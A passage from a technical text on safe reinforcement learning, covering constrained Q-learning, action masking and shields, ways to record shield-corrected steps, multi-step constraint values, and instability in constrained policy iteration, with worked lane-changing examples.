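The opposite mistake is to mask the target but let the agent choose from all actions. Constrained Q-learning does not lower the Q-value of an unsafe action. If the data contain the unsafe branch of the counterexample, its Q-value at the fork is still 3, the return for taking it once, and an unmasked agent at the fork would take it. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), which uses the constrained update to learn from demonstrations, therefore restricts the agent to permitted actions when it acts.

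*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes a DQN that sets the Q-values of infeasible actions to minus infinity before it picks an action and again when it calculates the loss. The loss must use the next state's mask. A program that stores one mask per transition can easily apply the current state's mask to the next state's Q-values by mistake, which may exclude a safe action and allow an unsafe one.

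### Learning from a fixed batch

Constrained Q-learning is still off-policy, because its target contains only the reward, the next state and that state's safe action set. The data can therefore come from an older policy, a random driver or a person, and the agent does not have to act at all during training.

Huegle and colleagues collected data this way in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The car shared a circular three-lane motorway with 30 to 60 vehicles and changed lanes at random whenever it could, while a safety module prevented unsafe changes. Because it chose at random, it tried both directions in many situations, which a careful commuter would not do.

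The constrained target does not make data collection safe by itself. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) therefore begins with a random behaviour policy that stays within a set of safe states. Designers can write this policy by hand or derive it from a dataset. It need not drive well, but it must vary its actions enough to explore. The method builds the behaviour policy into the learning target and then keeps the final policy close to it. CDQN needs only a safety test and a batch of transitions, but the designer must find a safe way to obtain the batch.

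A batch may contain actions that the test rejects, for example because a human driver broke the keep-right rule or the designer added a constraint after collecting the data. CDQN keeps these transitions and updates the rejected action's Q-value towards the return for taking that action once and obeying the constraints afterwards. If the Q-values are stored in a table, these updates don't affect behaviour, because neither the targets nor the agent's choices use the rejected action's value.

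In a neural network, transitions that broke a rule do affect the estimates for permitted actions, because all actions share weights. From a forbidden left turn into the fast lane, the network can still learn how a faster lane affects speed, which may improve its estimates for permitted lane changes. The same transition may also raise the estimated value of a similar but permitted manoeuvre that earns less. Only a trial will show whether keeping or dropping such transitions works better. Safe steps that the driver took after breaking a rule are worth keeping either way, because the network can learn from them how to continue from the resulting state.

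Gaps in the data are a harder problem. The constrained maximum excludes unsafe actions, but it includes every safe one, even those that never occur in the batch. If the recorded driver never overtook, the network can only extrapolate the value of overtaking. Without new experience to correct it, an overestimate persists and spreads to earlier states through the targets.

Conservative Q-learning addresses this problem. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) explains that it pushes Q-values down for one distribution of actions and up for the current policy's actions, to keep the policy's estimated value below its true value on average. It is easily confused with constrained Q-learning because both are abbreviated CQL, and Kalweit and colleagues use the abbreviation for their own tabular method. Conservative Q-learning discourages unfamiliar actions, whether or not they are dangerous,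 and may explore unsafely if used alone. A designer training an agent on a narrow batch of data may want to use both conservative and constrained Q-learning.

### Storing the safe action sets

With a fixed batch, the safety test also takes much less computation. The next state in a recorded transition never changes, so if the test is fixed, the set of safe actions in that state never changes either. The program can compute each set once and store it with the transition.

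Kalweit and colleagues trained on 500,000 transitions for 2.5 million updates. With three actions, computing every set once takes $500{,}000 \times 3 = 1.5$ million tests. If the program recomputes the sets at each update instead, with an illustrative batch size of 64, it needs

$$2{,}500{,}000 \times 64 \times 3 = 480 \text{ million tests}$$

Repeating the tests every time a transition is drawn takes 320 times as many tests as storing the sets, because training draws each transition 320 times on average. At a millisecond per test, storing the sets reduces the testing time from about five and a half days to 25 minutes. The sets need three bits per transition, or less than 200 kilobytes in total.

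It is often best to run the tests when the data are collected. A collision test may need the exact positions and predicted paths of nearby cars, while the transition may contain only the features that the network uses. Similarly, Boutilier and colleagues record the available actions at every step because it may be impossible to model how an advertising system decides which adverts are eligible. They report using DQN with these records on commercial-scale advertising and recommendation problems.

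Stored sets go out of date if the test changes. A program with a learned shield has to recompute them after each revision of the shield. Constraints that depend on the agent's future behaviour, such as a limit on lane changes over ten seconds, need new predictions as the policy improves.

### When the next state has no safe action

If the next state is a dead end, no actions remain for the maximum in the target. Code that marks unsafe actions with minus infinity then returns a target of minus infinity, and one such target makes the squared error infinite and can ruin the network's weights. A large negative number such as $-10^8$ is little better, because its squared error dominates the batch. The program should therefore check that at least one safe action remains before it takes the maximum.

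One option is to treat the dead end as the end of the episode, so that the target is just the reward. Whether this deters the agent depends on the sign of the rewards. A future return of 0 is the worst possible for the lane-changing car, which normally receives between 0 and 1 per step, but the best possible for the robot, which receives −1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a safe ten-step route to the goal has a return of about −6.5, while a dead end reached in one step would have a return of −1, so the robot would learn to head for dead ends. Its designer should instead give dead ends a value at least as low as the worst possible return, which is $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$.

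Another option is a default action that is always available. Boutilier and colleagues assume one, such as doing nothing, and mention ending the process as a variant. The lane-changing car can fall back on driving straight. The Q-learning target should follow the same rule as the agent. If the program counts the state as a disaster while the agent drives on, the Q-values describe a policy the agent doesn't follow.

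Some safety tests approve an action only if every state it can lead to still has a safe action. If the model is right, only rejected actions in a batch labelled with such a test can lead to a state with no safe actions. The program can drop those transitions without losing any data on approved actions. If an approved action does lead to such a state, the model, the recorded data or the code contains an error.

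### A tree with distracting branches

Kalweit and colleagues measured the effect on learning speed in an enlarged version of the counterexample, using an agent with a table of Q-values. The agent again has to choose the lowest path, which is safe and ends with a reward of 2. Above it is a safe path worth 1, and above that are one to ten distracting branches. Each branch offers more than 2 but passes through an unsafe state.

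They compared constrained Q-learning with reward shaping, in which the learner received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. This is the strongest possible penalty. In a table, a single visit settles the matter, because any average that includes minus infinity is itself minus infinity. (A neural network could not learn from such a reward, and even large finite penalties can make its training unstable.)

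Constrained Q-learning needed 25 per cent fewer samples to reach the optimal policy with one distracting branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. The reduction grows because the shaped learner has to discover each danger separately. If it entered one of ten branches at random on each attempt, it would need about 29 attempts on average to enter them all. The constrained learner has the safety test, so it can ignore the rewards behind the unsafe states from the start.

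The experiment therefore mostly measures how much it helps to know the dangers in advance. If the shaped learner had the same knowledge, its programmer could set the Q-values of all unsafe actions to minus infinity before training, and in a table this would give the same targets as constrained Q-learning. The comparison is still relevant to a designer who has a safety test and is deciding whether to use it in the update or rely on penalties alone.

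The size of the saving is specific to the tree. Every branch is a separate trap that looks better than the right answer, and a tabular learner cannot apply what it learns about one trap to the next. In driving, a network that learns not to cut in front of one lorry also learns something about the next, so penalties may be less wasteful. Both learners in the tree eventually reach the same optimal policy. The counterexample shows that constrained Q-learning can earn more reward than a filter, and in simulated driving Kalweit and colleagues found that safe policy extraction performed worst of the methods they compared.

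## Learning when the executed action differs from the chosen one

A stored transition records one action. This is enough with a mask, because the environment always receives the action the agent chose. A postprocessing shield, however, can replace the chosen action during training. Suppose the lane-changing car chooses "left" while another vehicle is alongside, the shield keeps it in its lane, and the car receives a reward of 0.8. The program can store this outcome under "left", under "keep lane", or once under each.

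### Four ways to record a corrected step

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records. In them, $a$ is the action the agent chose, $\tilde{a}$ is the safe action the shield executed, and $p$ is a penalty. The reward $r$ and next state $s'$ always come from the executed action.

| Record | Their name | What the program stores | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | naive | $(s, a, r, s')$ | On-policy learning |
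| Chosen action with a penalty | adaption penalty | $(s, a, r-p, s')$ | On-policy and off-policy learning |
| Executed action | safe action | $(s, \tilde{a}, r, s')$ | Off-policy learning |
| Both | both | $(s, a, r-p, s')$ and $(s, \tilde{a}, r, s')$ | Off-policy learning |

With a penalty of 1, the first record credits "left" with 0.8, the second credits "left" with −0.2, the third credits "keep lane" with 0.8, and the fourth contains both the second and the third. If the agent chooses a safe action, the action is not corrected, so all four records are the same.

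On-policy methods need the chosen action because they assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. Take the policy that gives "left" 0.5, "keep lane" 0.3 and "right" 0.2, with "left" unsafe and "keep lane" as its substitute. The executed actions are then "keep lane" 80 per cent of the time and "right" 20 per cent. Suppose every outcome has a return of 1, so that the policy has no reason to change. The average policy-gradient update to each logit is the action's share of the records minus its probability under the policy. With chosen actions, this is zero for all three. With executed actions, it is −0.5 for "left", +0.5 for "keep lane" and 0 for "right", so the policy drifts towards whatever the shield substitutes. (Huang and Ontañón's "naive masking" makes the same error. The "naive" record, despite its name, avoids it.)

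An off-policy learner can safely learn from the executed action. "Keep lane" earned 0.8 and led to $s'$, and Q-learning can use that transition whether the agent or the shield picked the action.

If the agent submits a ranking of actions, one step can provide several updates. Alshiekh and colleagues update the executed action and every action that the shield rejected, so a ranking of three unsafe actions leads to four updates. In their grid worlds, agents with longer rankings learned faster, which either the additional updates per step or the better substitutes for unsafe actions could explain.

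The agent learns about a rejected action from either the reward it received for the substitute or a punishment in place of that reward. Unlike subtracting a penalty, replacing the reward can encourage unsafe choices when ordinary rewards are negative. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the punishment is −0.5, the agent gets a higher reward for choosing an unsafe action than for choosing the substitute directly.

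### Why crediting the chosen action leaves the optimum unchanged

If an agent with a table of Q-values chooses "left" but "keep lane" is executed instead, crediting the result to "left" does not change the optimal values of the safe actions, as long as the rule for choosing substitutes is fixed.

Let $\rho(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the shield substitutes safe action $b$ in state $s$. Krasowski and colleagues describe the decision process that results if the shield counts as part of the environment. Safe actions keep their rewards and transition probabilities $P$. An unsafe action $u$ gets the averages over its substitutes:

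$$r_\rho(s,u) = \sum_{b \in S(s)} \rho(b \mid s)\, r(s,b), \qquad P_\rho(s' \mid s,u) = \sum_{b \in S(s)} \rho(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,b)$$

The optimal Q-value of any action is its expected reward plus the discounted best value in the next state. Inserting the two averages gives

$$Q^*(s,u) = \sum_{b \in S(s)} \rho(b \mid s)\, Q^*(s,b) \;\le\; \max_{b \in S(s)} Q^*(s,b)$$

When a safe action replaces an unsafe one, the unsafe action's value is the average value of its possible substitutes, so it cannot exceed the value of the best safe action. If the safe actions are worth 1 and 2, the unsafe action is worth 1.5 when the substitute is picked uniformly at random, and 1 or 2 when the substitute is fixed.

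The maximum over all actions therefore equals the maximum over the safe action set in every state, and the equation for the safe actions is the one that constrained Q-learning solves. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so both methods assign the same values to the safe actions. An agent that credits its chosen actions therefore does not need a masked learning target. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and colleagues (2020) similarly found that Q-learning needs no modification under action projection if it credits the chosen action.

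Subtracting a penalty $p \ge 0$ from the reward at each correction gives

$$Q^*(s,u) = \sum_{b \in S(s)} \rho(b \mid s)\, Q^*(s,b) - p \;\le\; \max_{b \in S(s)} Q^*(s,b) - p$$

The unsafe action's value still cannot exceed that of the best safe action, so the values of the safe actions stay the same however large the penalty is. A positive penalty also breaks the tie that occurs when an unsafe action's substitute is the best safe action. Without the penalty, the two actions have exactly the same value, and the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one.

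This result is about optimal values. An on-policy learner that keeps exploring instead estimates the value of its own behaviour, including its occasional unsafe choices. If it chooses an unsafe action on 10 per cent of steps in some region and the penalty is 10, the penalties lower its reward there by an average of 1 per step. The learner may then avoid a good route only because many actions along it are unsafe.

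### A false value that nothing corrects

Crediting only the executed action can fail even when the agent stores its action values in a table. For example, suppose that in the last state of an episode, two safe actions are worth 1 and 2, and an unsafe action has a starting value of 5. The agent chooses the unsafe action, but the shield executes the action worth 2, and the program credits that action instead. The unsafe action's value stays at 5 because the shield never executes it.

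An earlier state might have one action that leads here with no immediate reward and another worth 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. But an ordinary learning target takes the maximum over all actions, so it uses the false 5 and gives $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The agent therefore prefers the first action. It earns less than expected every time, but more experience does not correct this because none of it updates the 5.

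The first of two fixes is to mask the learning target, as in constrained Q-learning, which lowers the earlier estimate to 1.8. The incorrect value of 5 stays in the table, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action in the last state and the shield keeps correcting it. This does no harm while the shield is on, but the intervention rate becomes useless as a measure of what the agent has learned.

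The second repair also credits the chosen action. If the substitute is always the action worth 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first correction lowers the chosen action's estimate from 5 to 4.7, and after 22 corrections it is about 2.3. With a penalty of 1, the estimate approaches 1 instead of 2. After 14 corrections it is below 2, and the agent prefers the safe action. An agent that acts under a mask never chooses an unsafe action, so only the masked target can help it.

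### Limits of the derivation

The derivation assumes that each state and action has its own entry in a table. In a neural network, learning from a corrected step also changes the estimates for other states. If the car's network learns from many corrections that "left" keeps the car in its lane, it may undervalue "left" when the neighbouring lane is free. To represent the values correctly, the network has to learn where the result of the safety test changes, which is impossible if the test uses information that the network doesn't receive. Approximation errors can also push an unsafe action's estimate above that of the best safe action, so a masked target can still be useful with this record.

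For learning to converge, the rule for choosing substitutes must also stay the same during training, as Alshiekh and colleagues require. Replacing an unsafe action with the next one in the agent's ranking can break this condition if the program updates only the top choice's Q-value, because the substitute changes whenever the agent's other Q-values change order. Each update still comes from a safe action, but the unsafe action's estimate may have no fixed value to converge to.

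Changing the safety test causes more problems when the agent learns from a replay buffer. Suppose a designer improves the test so that it no longer rejects "left" in some state. Old records that store the chosen action still credit "left" with the results of staying in lane, the action that replaced it. Records that store the executed action remain correct because they describe what the environment did. Storing the executed action is therefore better for a learned shield that changes as data come in, provided that the program masks the target.

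The shield must stay on after training, whether the program credits the chosen action or the executed one. An agent that credits the chosen action learns only what happens when the shield corrects an unsafe choice, so its best policy may include unsafe choices. Penalizing those choices would remove them from the best policy if the agent's values were exact, but a trained agent has only estimates and may still choose them.

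### The records compared in simulation

Krasowski and colleagues tested the records on two simulated control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and keeping a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) hovering in place. They ran five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Two of the algorithms, DQN and one version of PPO, used a finite list of actions. The other three, a second version of PPO and the off-policy methods TD3 and SAC, used continuous actions. The shield either replaced an unsafe action with a randomly drawn safe one or projected it onto the closest safe one.

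On the quadrotor, the harder task, the penalty record led to the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate under both kinds of correction. Agents trained with it also earned more reward on average than agents with no safety mechanism. The reward curves leave out the penalty, so it does not skew the comparison. A constant penalty for each correction was enough to produce these results.

The two records that include the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because a random substitute is usually further from the agent's choice than a projected one, so the policy is less likely to have taken it. The harm was clear for PPO, as expected for an on-policy method. They recommend the penalty record where possible, and the executed-action record only for off-policy learning.

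The tasks may have favoured the penalty. The hovering point lies well inside the safe region, so a penalty that keeps the agent away from the boundary also pushes it towards its goal. But in the 15×9 grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learners with penalties settled on worse routes. The derivation shows that the optimal values there do not change if the punishment is no higher than the reward it replaces, so the routes were probably worse because the penalties changed which ones the robot explored. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments, or fail if the agent learns to exploit the reward or pursues the wrong goal.

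### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examine a related choice for continuous actions. The designer can treat the safeguard as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the agent learns values for the actions it proposes, which corresponds to crediting the chosen action. In the second, it learns values for the executed actions, and training has to differentiate through the projection.

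The optimal values are provably the same whether the projection is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. In both cases, the policy proposes an action, the projection makes it safe, and the environment responds.

For some algorithms, even the individual updates are identical. In advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy network outputs action probabilities, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates don't depend on the action, so its update is the same whichever action is credited. The policy update uses the probability of the proposed action in both versions. If the two versions start from the same weights, they therefore produce the same agent.

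The two versions differ for TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is 2, the best is 1, and the policy proposes 5. Proposals of 4, 5 and 6 all become 2 and earn the same reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If the safeguard is part of the environment, a perfect critic's estimate is flat across these proposals, so the policy has no slope to follow back towards 1. A real critic's errors may leave some slope. If the safeguard is part of the policy, the critic's estimate has a slope at 2, but a small change in the proposal leaves the executed action at 2, so the derivative through the projection is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is.

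Markgraf and colleagues compared treating the safeguard as part of the environment with placing it inside the policy. They tested both on the pendulum, the quadrotor, a building's energy management and a navigation task with obstacles, with seven training runs per setting. With A2C, the two gave the same returns. With TD3, treating the safeguard as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the safeguard inside the policy failed to converge.

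Penalties proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions reduced the problem. With similar corrections to training, at least one variant with the safeguard inside the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the safeguard in the environment on each task. However, the variants with the safeguard inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, and the reported figures use the best of four penalty weights for each method. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, every correction made A2C slightly worse. This fits the suspicion that penalties help most when the task already draws the agent away from danger.

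The optimal values are also equal when the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, as the tabular derivation shows, and a policy-gradient update should still use the probability of the chosen action. The zero slope does not carry over, because a DQN compares the values of separate actions instead of adjusting one action gradually. Unsafe actions with the same substitute end up with the same value, but each safe action keeps its own, and the agent can switch to it directly. The proportional penalty does not always carry over either, because it needs a distance between actions. The usual alternative is a constant penalty.

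## Constraints that span several steps

One lane change on its own cannot break the rule "at most two lane changes in ten seconds". Whether a change now leads to a breach depends on what the car did just before and what it will do next, so checking only the current traffic is not enough to tell.

One solution is to add a memory of the car's recent decisions to the state. With a decision every two seconds, the rule covers five decisions, so the memory must record which of the last four were lane changes. At most two were, which leaves 11 possible memories. The rule then becomes an ordinary single-step constraint that rejects a lane change when the memory already contains two. "Keep lane" always passes, and the rule holds exactly.

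This works because the rule counts the car's own actions. It doesn't work for a rule about consequences, such as allowing an optional lane change only if the car gains at least 0.25 metres per second over the next ten seconds. Kalweit and colleagues instead learn to predict such totals, and use the same method for both rules.

### Truncated constraint values

Let $j_t$ be a signal that the designer wants to limit, such as 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise. The truncated constraint value is the expected sum of this signal over the next $H$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

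$$\mathcal{J}_H^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,j_t + j_{t+1} + \dots + j_{t+H-1} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

(Kalweit and colleagues print the sum with one more term, but their update rules produce $H$ terms. So does the definition in *Composite Q-learning* (2019), the earlier paper from which they take truncated values.)

An action passes if its value is at most a threshold $\beta$. The comfort rule has $H = 5$ and $\beta = 2$. For the speed rule, $j_t$ is the change in speed during one step, so the sum is the speed after five steps minus the current speed. The action passes if this difference is at least 0.25.

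The agent learns the values one horizon at a time. The one-step value needs only the observed signal, and each longer horizon adds that signal to the next-shorter value in the next state:

$$\mathcal{J}_1(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{J}_1(s,a) + \alpha\, j$$

$$\mathcal{J}_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{J}_h(s,a) + \alpha\left(j + \mathcal{J}_{h-1}(s',a^*)\right)$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the current policy would take in $s'$, which is the safe action with the highest Q-value.

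In an example with $H = 3$, a car is stuck behind a lorry. Its policy is to go left, keep its lane while alongside the lorry, and go right once it is past. After each step alongside, it is past the lorry with probability 0.6 and still alongside with probability 0.4. Once back in the right-hand lane, it stays there.

| State and action | $\mathcal{J}_1$ | $\mathcal{J}_2$ | $\mathcal{J}_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
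| Behind the lorry, "left" | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Behind the lorry, "keep lane" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alongside, "keep lane" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Past the lorry, "right" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-step value alongside the lorry is $0 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$. The three-step value of "left" behind the lorry adds the lane change, giving $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$. If the limit were one lane change in three steps, the test would reject "left" and allow "keep lane". During learning, if the current estimate for "left" were 1.2 and $\alpha = 0.1$, one such transition would raise it to 1.24.

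The difference between the values at neighbouring horizons shows when a lane change is likely. For "left", the probability of a lane change at the third step is $\mathcal{J}_3 - \mathcal{J}_2 = 0.6$. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses fixed-horizon values like these to explain policies.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no value function here is trained on its own estimates. The one-step value has a stable target, and once it settles, the two-step value has one too, and so on. This avoids the feedback that can make ordinary off-policy learning diverge with a neural network. But their argument assumes separate weights for each horizon, whereas Kalweit and colleagues use one network for all horizons and for the Q-values. The targets also depend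 on $a^*$, which can change whenever the Q-values do.

### Why the thresholds need no discount factor

A discount factor keeps an endless sum finite, but a sum of five terms doesn't need one for that. Without discounting, the sum stays in the units of the signal, so a threshold of 2 means two lane changes.

A discounted sum can't express the same limit. A common rule of thumb treats a discount factor $\gamma$ as a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so five steps give $\gamma = 0.8$. Two immediate lane changes, which the rule allows, then count as $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$. Three changes at the end of the ten seconds, which the rule forbids, count as $0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 = 1.56$. Any threshold that allows the first pattern also allows the second. Changing the penalty per lane change doesn't help, because it scales both totals equally.

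The truncated sum ignores everything after step $H$. This is harmless for a comfort rule, which ends after ten seconds, but not for the car approaching a cliff.

### CDQN with multi-step constraints

The extended algorithm trains the constraint values alongside the Q-values. It keeps the training loop of basic CDQN, but an action belongs to the safe action set only if its predicted value $\mathcal{J}_H$ is also within the threshold. After each update of the Q-network, the algorithm does two more things for every multi-step constraint.

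1. Compute a target for every horizon. The target is $j$ for $h = 1$ and $j + \mathcal{J}'_{h-1}(s',a^*)$ for longer horizons, where $\mathcal{J}'$ is a slowly changing copy of the constraint network.
2. Reduce the squared error of the constraint values at all horizons, then update $\mathcal{J}'$.

The agent applies the same extended test when it drives. For the lane-changing car, the network outputs three Q-values and 15 comfort values, one for each combination of five horizons and three actions.

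The algorithm is circular because the policy picks from the safe action set, which itself depends on constraint values that predict what the policy will do. A single-step constraint fixes the set before learning starts, but with a multi-step constraint the set can change after every update, even if the traffic and the rule stay the same. "Keep lane" can also fail the constraint check if the policy is about to change lanes three times.

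### The theorem on constrained policy iteration

Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy in every state, switches each state to the best action according to those values, and repeats. Kalweit and colleagues state that a constrained version converges to the optimal deterministic policy for a problem with multi-step constraints. In their proof, $\mathcal{J}_H^{\pi_k}(s \mid a)$ counts the constraint violations over $H$ steps if the agent takes $a$ and then follows the current policy $\pi_k$. The safe action set in round $k$ contains the actions with a count of zero:

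$$S^{\pi_k}(s) = \{a : \mathcal{J}_H^{\pi_k}(s \mid a) = 0\}$$

The next policy takes the best action in this set. The proof then argues that values never fall from one round to the next:

$$V^{\pi_k}(s) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S^{\pi_k}(s)} Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) \;\le\; V^{\pi_{k+1}}(s)$$

It takes optimality from the standard result for policy iteration. Kalweit and colleagues leave further theoretical analysis to future work.

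The following is an independent check of the proof, not a published result. The left-hand inequality holds only if the current policy's own action is in $S^{\pi_k}(s)$, but the proof instead establishes that the *next* policy's action is in that set. If the starting policy breaks a rule in every state and $H$ is at least 2, every action has a count of at least 1, because the policy breaks a rule on the following step. Every set is then empty, and the proof does not specify what the agent should do.

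The theorem does hold if the starting policy breaks no rule in any state. An action's count is then zero exactly when the action passes the single-step test, since the policy adds no violations later. The next policy chooses only such actions, so it breaks no rule either. The safe action set therefore stays the same in every round, and the standard proof applies. But $H$ no longer matters, and the result covers only what constrained Q-learning already does with single-step constraints.

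If some states have no safe action, $H$ matters because a short horizon may let the agent enter one. In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) handle this case for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions by considering violations over an unlimited horizon. The update maximises reward in states where the current policy can stay safe forever, and minimises a measure of future violations elsewhere. They prove that the safe region never shrinks and that the method converges to the best safe policy.

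The larger gap is between the theorem, which requires zero violations, and the algorithm, whose comfort rule allows an expected total of up to 2. With a threshold above zero, an action can pass because the current policy causes few violations, then fail once the policy starts using that action.

### A policy that never settles

The problem arises even on a road with two lanes. Suppose each lane change gives a reward of 1, keeping the lane gives 0, and at most one change is allowed in any two steps, so $H = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The state is only the car's current lane.

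| Current policy | $\mathcal{J}_2$ of "change" | $\mathcal{J}_2$ of "keep" | Safe actions | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 1 | 0 | both | always change |
| Always change | 2 | 1 | "keep" only | always keep |

Policy iteration alternates between these two policies forever, and one of them breaks the limit at every opportunity.

*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) gives an example of the same instability, with a limit of 0.85 on the probability of ever reaching a failure state. The agent chooses between moving towards the failure and away from it, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.3. Moving towards the failure ends the episode sooner, which saves step costs. If the current policy is to move away, moving towards the failure once and then following that policy has a failure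 probability of about 0.82, which passes the test. If the agent then changes its policy to always move towards the failure, the probability rises to 0.89 and the test rejects the move. The agent switches back, and the cycle repeats.

They cite the preprint *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, which appears to address a similar problem, but its examples don't show the instability. The instability is easy to miss because, with a neural network, the switching can look like ordinary training noise.

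The remedy is to build the set of allowed actions one horizon at a time. The one-step risk doesn't depend on any policy, so it gives a stable first set and a first policy. The method then computes the two-step risk for that policy, and an action must pass both tests. Each longer horizon can only remove actions, so with finitely many actions the set must eventually stop changing. If no action passes, the agent takes the least risky one. On a grid with a cliff, ordinary value iteration kept switching for risk limits around 0.8 and sometimes judged an unsafe policy safe, while the new method settled within 15 iterations.

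This makes the method more cautious than the constraint requires. On the two-lane road, "change" passes at horizon 1 but fails at horizon 2, and the method never rechecks it. The car therefore stays in its lane forever, even though changing lanes on every second step would be within the limit.

Other methods limit how the policy may change. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Chow, Nachum and colleagues start from a policy that already meets the limit and construct a Lyapunov function, an upper bound on the cost still to come from each state. Any new policy that satisfies a condition on this bound in every state also meets the limit. They prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one only if the starting policy is close enough to optimal. Their methods include a safe version of DQN.

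In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) add an estimate of the cost already incurred to the cost still to come. Their guarantee requires the action probabilities in each state to change by at most the unused budget divided by $2 D T^2$, where $D$ is the largest cost per step and $T$ is the length of the episode. With 100 steps, costs of at most 1 and an unused budget of 1, the limit is 0.00005. A DQN that switches from one action to another changes a probability from 0 to 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

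### Averages and random policies

Even a perfectly learned $\mathcal{J}_5$ is an average. A car that makes four lane changes half the time and none otherwise has an expected total of 2, so it passes even though it breaks the rule whenever it makes four.

Limits on averages can also favour policies that choose at random. On the two-lane road, a car that changes lanes with probability 0.5 at each step averages one change every two steps and earns 0.5 per step. No deterministic policy based only on the current lane does as well within the limit, since the best one changes lanes once and then stops. But the random policy changes lanes twice in a quarter of all two-step periods. Pruning cannot produce this policy, because choosing "change" and then following the policy gives an expected total of 1.5 changes, which fails the test.

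In constrained MDPs with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy with $L$ constraints may need to randomise in up to $L$ states, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015). *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) illustrates why this can be undesirable with the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, but the paper offers an efficient approximation. Because the best policy may need to randomise when the constraint limits an expected total, "the optimal deterministic policy" in the theorem of Kalweit and colleagues may earn less than that policy.

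### Learned cost values in recent shields

A verified constraint covers every behavior that a model allows. A learned constraint value estimates an average, may be wrong in unfamiliar states, and goes out of date when the policy changes. Kalweit and colleagues sensibly use a predictive traffic model to avoid collisions and learned values only for comfort. Two papers from 2026 use learned values for safety.

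*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the circularity by training two policies. The task policy maximises reward, while a backup policy learns only to avoid violations. An action passes if taking it and then following the backup policy keeps the probability of ever breaking the rule below a small limit. Otherwise the backup policy picks the action. The safe action set therefore doesn't depend on the task policy. The per-step limits must add up to no more than the total permitted risk, so a total of 5 per cent over 100 steps leaves 0.05 per cent per step.

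RECREG also adds memory to the state, using an automaton that tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. On the two-lane road, the automaton would record whether the car has just changed lanes, and the backup policy would keep the car in its lane. The shield would then allow a lane change on every second step, which neither version of policy iteration achieves.

The guarantee depends on what the agent knows. If it knows the exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If it uses a model estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it has no model, it learns the risk values directly. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that these values converge, but this does not make the agent safe before they do. The theory covers tabular methods. The version with neural networks reduced violations in experiments, but its guarantee requires a well-calibrated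 model.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares each action's predicted future cost with what remains of the episode's budget. Several networks predict the cost, and the shield uses the highest prediction. Subtracting past costs from the budget serves the same purpose as a memory of recent lane changes. In the main version, the shield keeps an action that is predicted to exceed the budget but multiplies its probability by $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the predicted excess, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If a policy gives "left" 0.5, "keep lane" 0.3 and "right" 0.2, and only "left" is predicted to exceed the budget, by 1.5, the car still goes left 18 per cent of the time.

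A stricter version does remove such actions, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost if none fits the budget. The two versions gave similar results in most tests. The main version earned more reward than an existing safe agent on four of five tasks, and its average cost was the same or lower on all five. Kwon and colleagues describe the learned margin as a soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate. Their formal bound includes the errors in the cost predictions and in the learned model, so it is loose when those errors are large.

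## The highway lane-changing experiments

Constrained Q-learning grew out of research on motorway driving, and most of the evidence for it comes from simulated traffic. Four studies from 2018 to 2020 progressed from a lane-changing agent with a collision check to agents that obey several traffic rules at once and learn from demonstrations. Joschka Boedecker of the University of Freiburg and Moritz Werling of BMW worked on all four studies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

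### From 13 features to any number of cars

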